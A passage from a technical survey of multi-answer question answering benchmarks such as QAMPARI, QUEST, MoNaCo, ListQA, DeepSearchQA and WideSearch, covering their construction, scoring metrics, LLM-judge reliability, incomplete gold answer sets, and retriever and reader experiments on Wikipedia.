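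Other researchers have since extended QUEST. *Reproducing Complex Set-Compositional Information Retrieval* (2026) describes QUEST+Variants, a version with 11,854 queries, in which companion queries connect the same categories differently. Like RoMQA's groups, these queries test whether a system handles "and", "or" and "not" correctly.

### What generated questions make cheap, and what they distort

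Once the program is written, generating more questions takes almost no extra work. QAMPARI has 61,911 training questions, enough to train a model on, and nobody had to check their answers one by one. Each question also has a definite logical form, so researchers can compare scores on unions with scores on intersections, or scores on questions with one relation with scores on those with two.

The source database limits what the questions can be about. Amouyal and colleagues motivate their work with questions such as "Which plants can be grown in an apartment?", but their pipeline can generate that question only if Wikidata has a suitable relation or Wikipedia has a suitable table. They acknowledge that the method does not extend to arbitrary relations. Most of its questions are about facts that are easy to store in a database, such as who won, directed, wrote or belonged to something.

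A program gave the workers who wrote RoMQA's questions a set of conditions, and they expressed it in English. The workers did not choose what to ask, so a question can be "human-written" even if nobody was curious about the answer.

Amouyal and colleagues also warn that a developer could reverse-engineer QAMPARI by training a system to translate each question back into its query, such as r(e), and run it on Wikidata. The system would recover most of the answer list without reading any passages. A model could also learn patterns in the templates without the developer intending it. The researchers therefore recommend using QAMPARI together with benchmarks built in other ways. Malaviya and colleagues address the problem in QUEST by removing the category labels from its articles and barring systems from using outside information when answering.

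Both Wikidata and Wikipedia's categories are incomplete, so some correct answers are missing from the gold answer sets. *Reproducing Complex Set-Compositional Information Retrieval* avoids this by using a made-up collection of 50,000 entities, each described by an explicit list of attributes, and generating 700 set queries over it. The gold answer sets are exact by construction. But a list of attributes is much easier to interpret than an article, so the collection tests set operations but is a weak test of reading comprehension.

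### Splitting a hard question into easy ones

Wolfson, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) started from the questions instead when they built *MONACO*. They gave crowd workers short descriptions of 28 imaginary people, including a history professor, an amateur chef and a political scientist, and asked what each person would want to know. The workers also saw a few keywords and five sample questions that would take a long time to answer, but no templates. One worker asked which traditional Bulgarian dishes would be safe to cook for a girlfriend who can't eat eggs or dairy.

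No single worker could be expected to answer questions that may need hundreds of pages. Wolfson and colleagues therefore had four experienced workers split each question into steps. One question asks which three professions were most common among the fathers of women who won the Oscar for best actress. It has five steps. In outline, they would be:

1. List the winners of the award.
2. For each winner, find her father.
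3. For each father, find his profession.
4. Group the fathers by profession and count them.
5. Return the three largest groups.

Workers answer the lookups in steps 1 to 3, and a program does the rest. It uses the list from step 1 to generate a separate question about each winner's father, then one about each father's profession. Once workers have answered these, it does the counting and sorting. The program has 31 such operations, including grouping, comparing and averaging.

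In this way, 1,315 questions led to 90,773 intermediate ones. Of these, 8,549 ask for a list, 40,125 for a yes or no, and 42,099 for some other single answer. Ten workers answered the intermediate questions from Wikipedia and recorded the page, section and sentence or table column that supported each answer.

The father question has both breadth and depth. Finding each profession takes three dependent lookups, and a system has to repeat the last two for every winner, but the final answer has only three items. Another question, "What was the youngest team in the NBA in 2021?", has one answer but requires information from 550 pages. MoNaCo's questions require a system to gather many facts but not always to give many answers, so some of them are not multi-answer questions by the definition used here, although they usually contain one as a step.

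Wolfson and colleagues used different checks for lists and for single answers. Two workers answered each list question, and the researchers accepted the result if the shared items made up more than 77% of the longer list and the lengths differed by less than 25%. If one worker found ten items, the other found nine and they shared eight, the overlap would be 80% and the lists would pass. The shared items became the gold list, so the three items that only one worker found would be left out. An omission at this stage can carry through to the final answer, because the program won't generate a question about the father of an actress who is missing from the first list.

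For single answers, a worker and GPT-4o each answered the question, and a model compared their responses. If they disagreed, the question went to another worker, until two answers matched. This saves money but misses errors that the worker and GPT-4o both make. Popular misconceptions and outdated facts are the most likely shared errors. The researchers also reviewed the final answers and kept 1,315 of the 1,851 collected questions.

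Even with these savings, the method is expensive. Workers earned $0.50 for a list and $0.20 for a single answer, so with two workers for each list, the intermediate answers would cost roughly $25,000, or $19 per finished question. That excludes the writing, the splitting, the repeated work and the researchers' time.

### Lists from a single table

Human-written questions take less work to collect when the writer sees the answers first. For *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026), 44 annotators looked for Wikipedia tables on popular subjects and wrote questions whose answers were lists of 3 to 10 items from each table. Some answers contain only names, such as the Bruno Mars songs nominated for a particular choreography award. Others include details about each item, such as the award bodies that nominated *John Wick: Chapter 4* for its stunts, with the recipient and result of each nomination.

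A second annotator checked every question. Of those submitted, 39% passed without changes, 51% needed corrections, mostly to wording, and 10% were discarded. The researchers then audited 481 of the finished questions and found errors in eight, or 1.7%. This is good evidence that the answers match the tables they came from, but weaker evidence that they are complete, because the audit did not include a check for items missing from the tables.

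ListQA is large, with 9,045 questions, but its lists are short, with a mean of 4.7 answers and a median of 4. By design, one table contains the whole list, so a system that finds the right page has found every answer. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran built ListQA mainly to test what models can recall from memory, where the location of the evidence doesn't matter, but it would be a weak test of gathering information from many passages.

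Looking at a table also influences what people ask. A writer with an awards table open can easily add a condition for each column, even if few people would want that combination. Because of the subjects the annotators chose, 78% of the questions concern the United States.

### Questions for the open web

*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) contains 900 prompts in 17 fields, written by expert annotators and not restricted to Wikipedia. The prompts are for search agents, which are language models that run their own searches and decide when to stop. Some prompts have a single answer and others have a set, which may be a list of everything that meets a condition or the combined answers to several smaller questions.

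Each prompt went through three phases of checking:

1. Three reviewers researched the question independently, without seeing the writer's answer.
2. The researchers compared the reviewers' answers with the writer's.
3. If they differed, someone worked out whether the original answer needed correcting, a reviewer had made a mistake, or the prompt was unclear. Unclear prompts were dropped.

Having a reviewer answer the question from scratch is a stricter test than checking an answer against its source page, which is what ListQA's annotators did. The reviewer may find items the writer missed or read the question in a way the writer had not considered.

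Gupta and colleagues describe every task as a "causal chain", in which each step depends on the one before, but their examples only partly fit. One task is to find all countries with a population of one to two million, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023. The three conditions are independent, like those in QUEST's A ∩ B ∩ C, so a system can check them in any order. The prompt also gives the source, so three tables might be enough to answer it.

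Another example does have dependent steps. It starts with British cities where the average house costs less than £200,000, keeps the five English ones with the most green space, and then keeps the three of those with the highest employment rates. Unlike in a plain list of conditions, the order matters here because one step takes a "top five" partway through. A system can't swap the last two steps, since the three cities with the highest employment rates overall may not be among the five greenest.

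Wong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WideSearch*, began with questions that people had really put to a computer system. Each task asks an agent to fill in a table. One asks for the minimum grade requirements of certain engineering courses at the eight Ivy League universities in the United States and the Group of Eight in Australia. The agent has to identify the 16 universities and then find the same details for each. Raw queries are often vague, so the researchers selected and processed them in five stages:

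1. Annotators chose queries that called for a broad search and rewrote them to be clear.
2. An annotator compiled a full answer from the web, recording the time taken, the searches made and the pages used.
3. The researchers put each question to several strong models without search tools, and discarded it if any of them gave a complete and correct answer.
4. They discarded tasks that had taken the annotator less than 10 minutes or fewer than 10 pages.
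5. They scored a sample response to each task both automatically and by hand, and revised the task until the two scores were at least 95% similar.

For long lists, the memory test in the third stage shows only that memory is not enough for a perfect score. One task is to list every Taylor Swift concert from January 2010 to May 2025, with five details for each. The gold table has 533 rows, or 2,665 cells. A model could recall 95% of those cells and the question would still stay in the benchmark, because the answer would be incomplete.

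The rewriting and the minimum effort requirement also make the tasks less typical of what users ask. The tasks came from real needs, but the researchers kept only the laborious ones. The final set has 200 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. In a study of 100 of them, people took an average of 2.33 hours per task. Wong and colleagues describe this work as "more repetitive than cognitively complex", which is close to what Voorhees said about list questions two decades earlier.

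### How the datasets compare

| | Questions | Mean answers | Median answers | Evidence per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAMPARI | 63,911 (2,000 for evaluation) | 13.2 | 7 | about 13 pages |
| RoMQA | about 28,000 | 108.6 | 11 | 42 to 52 pieces of text |
| QUEST | 3,357 | 10.5 | not reported | about 10.5 articles |
| MoNaCo | 1,315 | not reported | not reported | 43.3 pages (median 12) |
| ListQA | 9,045 | 4.7 | 4 | one table |
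| DeepSearchQA | 900 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| WideSearch | 200 | about 1,470 table cells | not reported | 44.1 pages |

Averages can mislead because a few very large questions pull them up. RoMQA has a mean of 108.6 answers per question but a median of 11, which is much closer to QAMPARI's median of 7 than the means suggest. Similarly, the largest questions in MoNaCo need hundreds of pages, but the median question needs 12.

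The last column also mixes different kinds of count. MoNaCo's 43.3 is the number of pages that contain the gold evidence. WideSearch's 44.1 is the number of pages people opened while working on a task, including those they used to double-check facts. Answering a WideSearch task might need far fewer pages. RoMQA has a range because Zhong and colleagues give a mean of 41.6 pieces of evidence text in one place and 52 sentences in another.

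Most of the human-written datasets are small, which makes their scores less precise. If a system gets half the questions entirely right, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points on WideSearch's 200 tasks and 10 points on the 100 tasks in one language. It is about 3 points on DeepSearchQA or MoNaCo, and 1 point on ListQA. Small datasets are also of little use for training. Amouyal and colleagues can train a model on QAMPARI because it has tens of thousands of questions.

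### Answers that go out of date

Lists go out of date more easily than single answers, since one new item is enough to make a list incomplete. "Who was drafted by the Brooklyn Nets?" can gain new answers every year. To avoid this problem, QAMPARI uses a fixed copy of Wikipedia from August 2021, and QUEST uses one from June 2022. This works as long as a system reads only the dataset's copy. A model that has learned about later drafts, or that searches the live web, can lose marks for correct answers that are missing from the copy.

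Human-written questions often concern the present, so their answers are especially likely to go out of date. Wolfson and colleagues expect the answers to 16.1% of MoNaCo's questions to change every year, those to another 34.1% to change every few years, and the rest to stay the same. They publish the date of each answer so that later users can account for this, but the gold answers stay fixed.

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran put dates in ListQA's questions. For example, they ask which branches of a café chain opened between 2000 and 2024 rather than where the chain has branches, so the list of answers should not change when more branches open. Gupta and colleagues similarly tie prompts to a particular year or publication, such as the 2020 census. However, nobody can use these questions to test whether a system finds current information, a common reason for searching the web.

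Even when a question fixes the date, its source can change or disappear. If an agency takes down or reorganises the page with its 2020 figures, the gold answer to a DeepSearchQA prompt remains true, but an agent may no longer be able to find it. Gupta and colleagues expect to need regular manual reviews for this reason. WideSearch has the same weakness, and the answers to some of its tasks may also change. The course requirements in the university example are for students starting in 2026, and a university can revise them after the annotator has filled in the table.

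## Scoring a set of answers

A list of answers can leave out correct items, include wrong ones, or both, while the answer to a single-answer question is either right or wrong. The list's score depends on how heavily each fault counts, how the scoring program matches different names for the same item, and whether the gold answer set is complete.

### Precision, recall and F1

Let G be the gold answer set for a question and S the set of answers that a system returns. S ∩ G is then the set of correct answers the system found, and vertical bars give the number of items in a set. Gupta and colleagues use the standard definitions:

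precision = |S ∩ G| / |S|

recall = |S ∩ G| / |G|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of returned answers that are correct, and recall is the share of gold answers that the system returned. A stricter score, exact set match, is 1 if the system returns all the gold answers and no others, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a question has 13 gold answers, about the average in QAMPARI, and a system returns 10 answers, of which 8 are correct. Its precision is 8/10, or 0.80, and its recall is 8/13, or 0.62. Its F1 is 0.70 and its exact set match is 0.

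F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. This prevents a system from scoring well by returning as many answers as it can. A system that returned 1,000 names, including all 13 answers, would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.013. The ordinary average of those is 0.51, but F1 is 0.03. F1 protects less against this strategy when there are few wrong answers to choose from. In one version of RoMQA, a system gets 100 candidates and has to pick out the correct ones. Zhong and colleagues found that accepting all 100 earns an F1 of 33.5 out of 100, so a score of 35 on that test shows almost no ability.

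When G has one member and the system returns one answer, the overlap is either one item or none, so precision, recall, F1 and exact set match are all 1 or all 0. The exception is a system that hedges. If it says that "Brazil and Italy" won the 1994 World Cup, its recall is 1, its precision is 0.5 and the formula gives an F1 of 0.67. Gupta and colleagues count this as a failure. (F1 scores for lists are not comparable with the word-overlap F1 scores for HotpotQA and MuSiQue.)

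F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but users may care more about one than the other. For the MoNaCo question about Bulgarian dishes without eggs or dairy, one wrong dish could make someone ill, while a missing dish does little harm. Someone checking which countries have ratified a treaty may care as much about missing countries as about wrong ones.

### All or nothing

Exact set match becomes much harder as lists get longer. Suppose a system gets each item right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent. It will get a three-item list entirely right 86% of the time, a 13-item list 51% of the time (0.95¹³), and a 50-item list 8% of the time. Wrong extra items would lower these figures further. The WideSearch task on Taylor Swift's concerts has 2,665 table cells, so a system would need to get each cell right 99.97% of the time to have an even chance of a perfect table.

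Real errors tend to cluster in the hardest questions, so more answer sets are entirely correct than if errors were independent. The gap between F1 and exact match is still large. On the 100-candidate version of RoMQA, the best system that searched for its own evidence had an F1 of 63.8 but got only 7.0% of the sets exactly right. With the correct evidence supplied, F1 rose to 95.0 and the share of sets exactly right rose to 71.5%.

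Amouyal and colleagues use two thresholds that fall between these extremes. They report the share of questions on which a system's F1 is at least 0.5, and the share on which its recall is at least 0.8. The system that found 8 of 13 answers would meet the first threshold but not the second.

Gupta and colleagues sort responses to DeepSearchQA into four classes, which show what kind of mistake an agent made. The table shows how they apply to a question with 13 gold answers.

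| Returned answers | Class | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 and nothing else | Fully correct | 1.00 |
| All 13 and 2 wrong ones | Correct with extraneous answers | 0.93 |
| 8 correct and 2 wrong | Partially correct | 0.70 |
| 1 correct and nothing else | Partially correct | 0.14 |
| 10 wrong | Fully incorrect | 0 |

The second class is meant to catch agents that keep adding answers after the list is complete. Examples are a list of the planets that includes Pluto and the answer "New Hampshire and Vermont" to a question about which states border Maine, when only New Hampshire does. Because "partially correct" covers everything from one answer out of 13 to 12 out of 13, the classes are more useful alongside F1 than as a replacement for it. The best agent in the paper had an average F1 of 81.9, but only 66.1% of its responses were fully correct.

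### Deciding whether two answers match

All these scores require a way to tell whether a returned answer is in the gold set. Amouyal and colleagues use aliases, the alternative names that Wikidata records for each entity. A gold answer counts as found if the system returns any of its names. This method takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it rejects a correct answer if Wikidata doesn't list the name the system used. For example, it could reject "NE Patriots" for the New England Patriots.

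Another option is to give credit for similar text. *MultiSpanQA* (Li, Vasardani and colleagues, 2022) studies questions whose answers are several separate pieces of one passage. Its partial-match score takes the longest string that a returned answer shares with any gold answer and divides that string's length by the length of the returned answer. "The University of Melbourne" scores 0.85 against "University of Melbourne", which seems reasonable, but "1995" would score 0.75 against "1994". The choice of rule makes a big difference. The same answers from one system had an F1 of 56.5 with exact matching and 75.2 with partial matching.

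Newer benchmarks use an LLM judge, a language model that checks whether two answers mean the same thing. In DeepSearchQA, the judge is Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. It takes the agent's whole response, marks each gold answer as present or absent, and lists any extra answers.

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran found that judging a whole list at once agreed poorly with human judgement. A judge tends to accept the list if most of it looks plausible. (DeepSearchQA's item-by-item checklist may reduce this problem.) For ListQA, they therefore match the items before judging them:

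1. A parser splits the returned list and the gold list into separate items.
2. A program measures how many words each returned item shares with each gold item.
3. An algorithm finds the set of pairs with the greatest total overlap, using each item at most once.
4. The judge, an OpenAI model called GPT-OSS-120B, decides whether each pair matches. Returned items without a partner count as wrong.

Ten returned answers and 13 gold ones make 130 possible pairs, but the judge has to consider only 10 of them. Using each item once also prevents double credit. If a system lists both *The Metamorphosis* and *Die Verwandlung*, only one can be paired with the gold answer, and the other will normally count as an error. DeepSearchQA's instructions to its judge do not mention duplicates, even though Gupta and colleagues say that removing them is one of the skills the benchmark tests.

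### How far to trust the judge

To test this method, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran had people grade 3,313 list items from 571 responses by three models. The program had paired 99.7% of the items correctly. The judge agreed with the human graders on 92.8% of items, and its F1 scores for whole responses correlated with theirs at r = 0.965.

The judge was slightly too strict, giving one model an average F1 1.4 points below the human graders' and another 2.8 points below. The choice of judge also matters a little, since one model's F1 ranged from 34.5 to 36.2 when four judges scored the same 9,045 responses. A one-point lead between two models could therefore be due to the judge, especially if different judges scored them.

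Some of the disagreement may come from the judge's instructions, which are inconsistent about extra details. One example accepts "Malia Obama" with a date of birth that the gold answer doesn't include. Another rejects a correct answer about Tom Brady's years with the New England Patriots because it adds career statistics that can't be verified from the gold answer.

Wong and colleagues report even closer agreement for WideSearch. Their program uses fixed rules for dates, numbers and web addresses, and leaves names and descriptions to an LLM judge. On 200 responses, one per task, it agreed with human graders 98.0% of the time, and three other judges gave nearly the same figure. However, the researchers had already revised these tasks to bring automatic and human scores into line, so the program might agree with human graders less often on new ones.

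Both tests measure whether the judge applies the gold answers as a person would. If a true answer is missing from the gold set, the judge and the human graders can agree perfectly and both be wrong.

### Items, rows and whole tables

When a question asks for details about each item, the score also depends on what counts as one answer. One ListQA question asks for large sports venues that opened in California between 2017 and 2024, with the city, capacity and home teams of each, among other details. The gold list has five venues. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, named three but left out one of the Chase Center's two home teams, so that item counted as wrong. The model's F1 was 0.50, and would have been 0.75 if only the venue names had counted.

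WideSearch first matches the rows of the returned table to those of the gold table, using a key such as the date of each concert. It then calculates an F1 score for individual cells, an F1 score for complete rows, and a success rate, which is the share of tables with every cell correct.

If an agent lists all 533 Taylor Swift concerts with the right dates but gets the venue wrong for 53 of them, its cell score is 98.0, its row score is 90.1, and its table counts as a failure. Errors in the key lower the scores more, because the program compares cells only in rows it has matched. A concert with the wrong date therefore gets no credit for its city or venue either.

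People also struggle to get whole tables right. Wong and colleagues gave 20 tasks to ten people, who worked alone with any tools they liked and no time limit. They averaged 82.4 on cells and 69.2 on rows, but only four of the 20 tables (20%) were perfect. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be from about 8% to 42%. Still, mostly correct work can have a low success rate on WideSearch.

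All these scores ignore the order of the answers, which is sometimes part of the question. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran also compare the lists position by position for the 14.6% of ListQA questions that require a particular order. One question asks for the first five shirt numbers that the Houston Rockets retired, in order. A model that gave all five numbers but put only one in the right place scored 1.00 on the ordinary measure and 0.20 on the ordered one.

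### When the gold answer set is incomplete

In the example with 13 gold answers, the system returned two answers that counted as wrong. If both are true and the benchmark's makers missed them, there are 15 true answers, and the system found 10 of them without errors. Its precision rises from 0.80 to 1, its recall from 0.62 to 0.67, and its F1 from 0.70 to 0.80.

The correction can also lower a score. If the system returned neither of the two missing answers, its recall falls to 8/15, or 0.53, and its F1 falls to 0.64.

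An incomplete answer list penalizes the best systems most. If a question has 15 true answers but the dataset lists only 13, a system that returns all 15 gets an F1 of 0.93, fails exact set match, and seems to be hedging with two extra answers. A system that returns only the 13 listed answers gets a perfect score, although it has missed two.

Even short lists of answers can be incomplete. The questions in MultiSpanQA come from Natural Questions, and Li and colleagues had three trained annotators check the original answers. The annotators changed the answers to 22% of the questions. When a question asked which countries the Danube flows through, for example, the original answer had only nine of the ten countries named in the passage. Some changes only corrected where an answer began or ended. Each list came from a single paragraph, where a missing item is easy to spot, so lists gathered from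 many articles are probably less complete.

Amouyal and colleagues tested how much gaps in QAMPARI's answer lists affect scores. One of the researchers spent 12 minutes on each of 200 random test questions, looking for further correct answers, and found at least one for 70% of the questions. The median number added was two, the mean was 3.13 and the maximum was 16. The researchers then rescored four systems, which combined two reader designs with two sets of training data. The table shows their scores before and after the additions.

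| Reader | Training data | Precision | F1 | Questions with F1 of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One passage at a time | QAMPARI | 28.9 → 33.6 | 30.7 → 32.8 | 23.0% → 29.5% |
| One passage at a time | QAMPARI and Natural Questions | 27.9 → 33.1 | 30.7 → 33.2 | 20.5% → 26.0% |
| 50 passages together | QAMPARI | 34.6 → 40.6 | 24.3 → 27.8 | 19.6% → 25.1% |
| 50 passages together | QAMPARI and Natural Questions | 37.0 → 42.9 | 26.8 → 30.6 | 20.6% → 24.6% |

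Precision rose by about five or six points, and the systems' F1 ranking stayed the same, except that a tie for first place was broken. Amouyal and colleagues conclude that the original test set is safe to use. That conclusion is reasonable for comparing systems like these, whose scores are low and fairly far apart.

This evidence supports other comparisons less strongly. The systems that read 50 passages together gained more F1 than the others, so the missing answers had not affected all systems equally. The ranking by share of questions with an F1 of at least 0.5 did change, and one system fell from second place to last. Four systems, all using the same keyword search, are also too few to show that rankings are stable in general.

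The check also can't show that the extended lists are complete. Twelve minutes is not enough to search Wikipedia for everyone who has worked for a football club, and Amouyal and colleagues acknowledge that even the extended lists have gaps. The 70% is therefore a minimum, and a system that returned exactly the true answers would fail exact set match on at least that share of these questions. On a question with seven listed answers and two missing ones, the median figures, its F1 would be 0.88. As systems improve, more of their apparent errors on QAMPARI are likely to be correct answers missing from the gold set.

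Newer benchmarks can still penalize a correct answer that is missing from their answer lists. In ListQA, the second annotators flagged missing items in 532 questions, which the researchers then corrected or discarded. But the annotators compared each answer only with its source table, and Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran acknowledge that a model loses marks for a true answer missing from that table. NIST's assessors read every system's list in 2004, so they could accept a correct answer that nobody had thought of. A program that compares answers with a fixed list can't do this, even if it uses a language model as the judge.

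### Averaging over short and long lists

A benchmark's overall score depends on how it combines questions with different numbers of answers. Suppose a system finds all three answers to one question and 20 of the 200 answers to another, and returns no wrong answers. Its F1 is 1 on the first question and 0.18 on the second, an average of 0.59. If the answers to both questions are pooled instead, the system has found 23 out of 203, and its F1 is 0.20.

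QAMPARI, ListQA and DeepSearchQA average scores over questions, so each question counts equally. This suits a user who asks one question at a time. Li and colleagues pool the answers from all questions, which gives longer lists more weight. Pooling makes less difference in MultiSpanQA, where 80% of questions have two or three answers, than it would in RoMQA, where a few questions with very long answer lists would determine most of the score.

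A system's average F1 can differ from the harmonic mean of its average precision and average recall, which can confuse readers. One QAMPARI system has an average precision of 28.2 and an average recall of 47.9. The harmonic mean of those is 35.5, but the reported F1 is 30.5 because QAMPARI calculates F1 for each question before averaging. DeepSearchQA's average also mixes two kinds of score, since its single-answer questions can only score 0 or 1 while its list questions can score anything from 0 to 1.

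### When a few examples are enough

For the version of RoMQA without candidates, Zhong and colleagues report precision at 10, the share of a system's first ten answers that are correct. They explain that some answer sets are too large to list in full and that users may only want examples. Someone who asks for British footballers, for instance, probably doesn't want all of them.

The measure works less well for short lists. If a question has only five answers and the program always divides by ten, even a perfect response scores 0.5. The median RoMQA question has 11 answers, so many questions probably have fewer than ten.

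Precision at 10 also removes much of the difficulty of producing a long list. A system can get full marks by naming ten famous footballers, without finding the obscure ones or deciding when to stop.

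## Experiments with retrievers and readers on Wikipedia

Suppose a question has 50 answers, each in a different passage, and the reader can take only 15 passages. Even with a perfect retriever, recall cannot exceed 15/50, or 30%, and a reader that makes no mistakes with those passages gets an F1 of 0.46. In general, if n answers are in n different passages and the reader takes K of them, recall is at most K/n. The limit is lower if each answer needs two passages, as it may in the Seattle Storm question, because 15 passages then cover only seven complete answers. It is higher if some passages contain several answers.

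The ceiling limits fewer questions than this example suggests. About 20% of QAMPARI's evaluation questions have more than 15 answers, and 3.5% have more than 50. Amouyal and colleagues tested systems that read 15, 50 or 200 passages, so a perfect system could have found every answer to most questions. Current language models can read much more text at once, which raises the ceiling.

### Finding the passages

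Amouyal and colleagues compared two retrievers, BM25 and DPR. BM25, a long-established formula, ranks passages by the words they share with the question. DPR, a dense retriever, uses a neural network to turn the question and every passage into vectors, or lists of numbers, and returns the passages whose vectors are most similar to the question's. The researchers took a version of DPR trained on Natural Questions and trained it further on QAMPARI.

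They measured recall in two ways. Answer recall is the share of gold answers whose names appear anywhere in the retrieved passages. It can count irrelevant passages, since a passage can mention the United States without saying anything about a Storm player. Evidence recall is the share of known evidence passages that the retriever returned, so it leaves out other passages that may support the answer equally well.

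| Passages retrieved | Answer recall, BM25 | Answer recall, DPR | Evidence recall, BM25 | Evidence recall, DPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.6% | 21.9% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 50 | 46.6% | 39.6% | 38.7% | 20.8% |
| 100 | 54.6% | 47.1% | 47.6% | 25.5% |
| 200 | 61.0% | 55.2% | 55.6% | 30.2% |

Retrieving 200 passages gives a system about 15 for every answer, but BM25 still missed 39% of the answers by the generous measure. DPR did worse, and by the strict measure it found only about half as much as BM25. The researchers suspect that DPR did worse because the questions contain rare entities, since earlier work had found it weaker than BM25 on such questions.

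### Reading the passages

The researchers then trained two readers from the same language model, T5-large. One reads each passage separately and gives an answer or marks the passage irrelevant. The system then pools the answers from 200 passages. The other reads 50 passages together, the most that fitted in memory, and writes a list of answers. The table shows their results after training on QAMPARI alone.

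| Reader | Retriever | Answer recall of the passages | Reader's recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, 200 passages | DPR | 55.2 | 36.2 | 41.1 | 32.8 |
| Separate, 200 passages | BM25 | 61.0 | 43.1 | 30.7 | 31.0 |
| Joint, 50 passages | BM25 | 46.6 | 25.1 | 36.8 | 28.3 |
| Joint, 50 passages | DPR | 39.6 | 7.8 | 39.1 | 12.5 |

The best F1 was 32.8. BM25 gave the separate reader passages with more of the answers, but the reader returned fewer wrong answers with DPR. Both readers also missed some answers that the retriever had found. With BM25, the separate reader returned about 70% as many answers as its passages contained, and the joint reader about 54%. Text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time, read 15 passages without training on the task and reached a recall of 20.0 and an F1 of 18.8.

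The separate reader had four times as many passages, so these results do not show that separate reading is better. In a fairer test, the gold-evidence run, Amouyal and colleagues gave both readers only the correct evidence passages for the development questions. The separate reader's recall rose from 43.7 to 71.5, and the joint reader's from 23.9 to 47.5. Both readers had therefore missed many answers because of failed searches, but the joint reader still missed more than half of the answers even when given all the evidence.

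Amouyal and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of reading many documents. The separate reader's result supports their explanation, since a model of the same size could find most of the answers when it read one passage at a time. The joint reader may have missed passages or ended its list too early. Either would be a failure of thoroughness, not of multi-step reasoning. T5-large is very small by current standards, so the result is little evidence of how well newer models would do. Wolfson and colleagues later ran a similar test on MoNaCo.

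With gold evidence, precision was only about 61 for the separate reader and 63 for the joint one. Some answers counted as wrong may be correct but missing from the gold set. Others may come from composition questions, whose evidence includes passages that link a player to a team without giving the player's country. A reader given only such a passage has to detect that it doesn't contain the answer.

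The joint reader, using BM25, scored 40.0 F1 on intersection questions from Wikidata and 22.2 on composition questions, although both types average about nine answers. It scored 23.1 on simple Wikidata questions, which average nearly 16 answers. An extra dependent hop therefore seems to have lowered this system's score about as much as having many more answers to find.

The comparison is not controlled, because the two question types use different relations. Keyword search also has less to work with on composition questions, which leave out the middle entity, than on intersection questions, which name both entities that matter. This is a common difficulty with a second hop, but it arises in the search and does not show that the reader had trouble reasoning.

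### Are long lists harder than single answers?

Amouyal and colleagues also trained the systems on QAMPARI and Natural Questions together. With BM25, the jointly trained system scored 47.2 on Natural Questions and 29.7 on QAMPARI. With DPR, it scored 53.1 and 12.5. The researchers conclude that questions with many answers are harder, and add that exact match, the measure used for Natural Questions, is much stricter than the one used for QAMPARI.

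When there is only one answer, a list F1 is also all or nothing, so exact match is not really stricter for this purpose. Natural Questions and QAMPARI also differ in where their questions come from, and QAMPARI's split by relation makes its test questions less like its training questions. DPR beat BM25 on Natural Questions but lost to it on QAMPARI, which suggests the subjects of the questions matter too.

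*Beyond Single Embeddings* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides a closer comparison. The researchers tested retrievers on QAMPARI and on AmbigQA, whose ambiguous questions come from Natural Questions, using the same collection of passages, the same method of turning passages into vectors, and the same measure for both. The measure is complete recall, the share of questions for which the top 100 passages contain every answer. The AmbigQA questions had 2.58 answers on average. The researchers used only QAMPARI questions with five to eight answers, and these averaged 6.09.

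Their strongest ordinary retriever on QAMPARI had a complete recall of 62.6% on AmbigQA and 11.7% on QAMPARI. Some drop is inevitable because QAMPARI questions have more answers to miss. If the retriever finds each answer independently, its score on AmbigQA, with 2.58 answers per question, implies a success rate of about 83% per answer. At that rate, it would find all of QAMPARI's 6.09 answers about 33% of the time. By this rough estimate, the longer lists explain about 30 points of the 51-point drop, and the rest comes from QAMPARI's individual answers being harder to find. Misses tend to cluster in the same questions, so the effect of length is probably smaller.

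### Intersection and difference in QUEST

In QUEST, one article is enough to judge each answer, and the difficulty lies in combining the conditions. Malaviya and colleagues trained a dense retriever to find 100 articles for each question and a classifier to select the ones that answered it. The retriever found 47.6% of the answers on average, compared with 19.7% for BM25, and found all of them for only 14.2% of the questions. Even with 1,000 articles, it found every answer for 40.8% of the questions. After classification, recall was 36.8, precision was 16.5 and F1 was 19.2.

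| Type of question | F1 |
|---|---|
| A | 27.4 |
| A ∪ B | 28.2 |
| A ∪ B ∪ C | 28.7 |
| A ∖ B | 19.3 |
| A ∩ B ∖ C | 12.2 |
| A ∩ B | 9.2 |
| A ∩ B ∩ C | 8.6 |

For A ∩ B, 83% of the classifier's wrong answers met one condition but not the other. Asked for 1991 novels set in Iceland, for instance, such a system might return a 1991 novel set elsewhere, in effect treating "and" as "or". The evidence on "not" is more mixed. Malaviya and colleagues write that most errors on difference questions came from ignoring the excluded condition, but this was true of 38% of the classifier's errors for A ∖ B and 68% for A ∩ B ∖ C.

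Intersections were the hardest questions in QUEST and the easiest in QAMPARI, probably in large part because of how each dataset was built. QUEST combined only categories that overlap slightly, so a system that ignores one condition will return many wrong answers. QAMPARI has no such rule. Many of the films Clint Eastwood directed are also films he produced, so a system that looks only for the director will still score well. A low score on intersections is therefore good evidence that a system handles "and" badly only if the dataset's questions require using both conditions.

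Gaps in Wikipedia's categories also make scores on QUEST too low. The researchers checked a sample of answers marked wrong and judged 28.8% of them to be right. If that rate held throughout, the system's precision would be about 41% instead of 16.5%, so most of its answers would still be wrong.

Newer retrievers have not solved the problem. *Reproducing Complex Set-Compositional Information Retrieval* compares 13 retrieval methods on QUEST's test questions. The best two were GritLM, a general-purpose model with seven billion parameters, and LogiCol, a much smaller model whose training groups together queries that differ only in their logic. Each found 41.9% of the answers in 100 retrieved articles, less than the 47.6% that the 2023 retriever found after training on QUEST.

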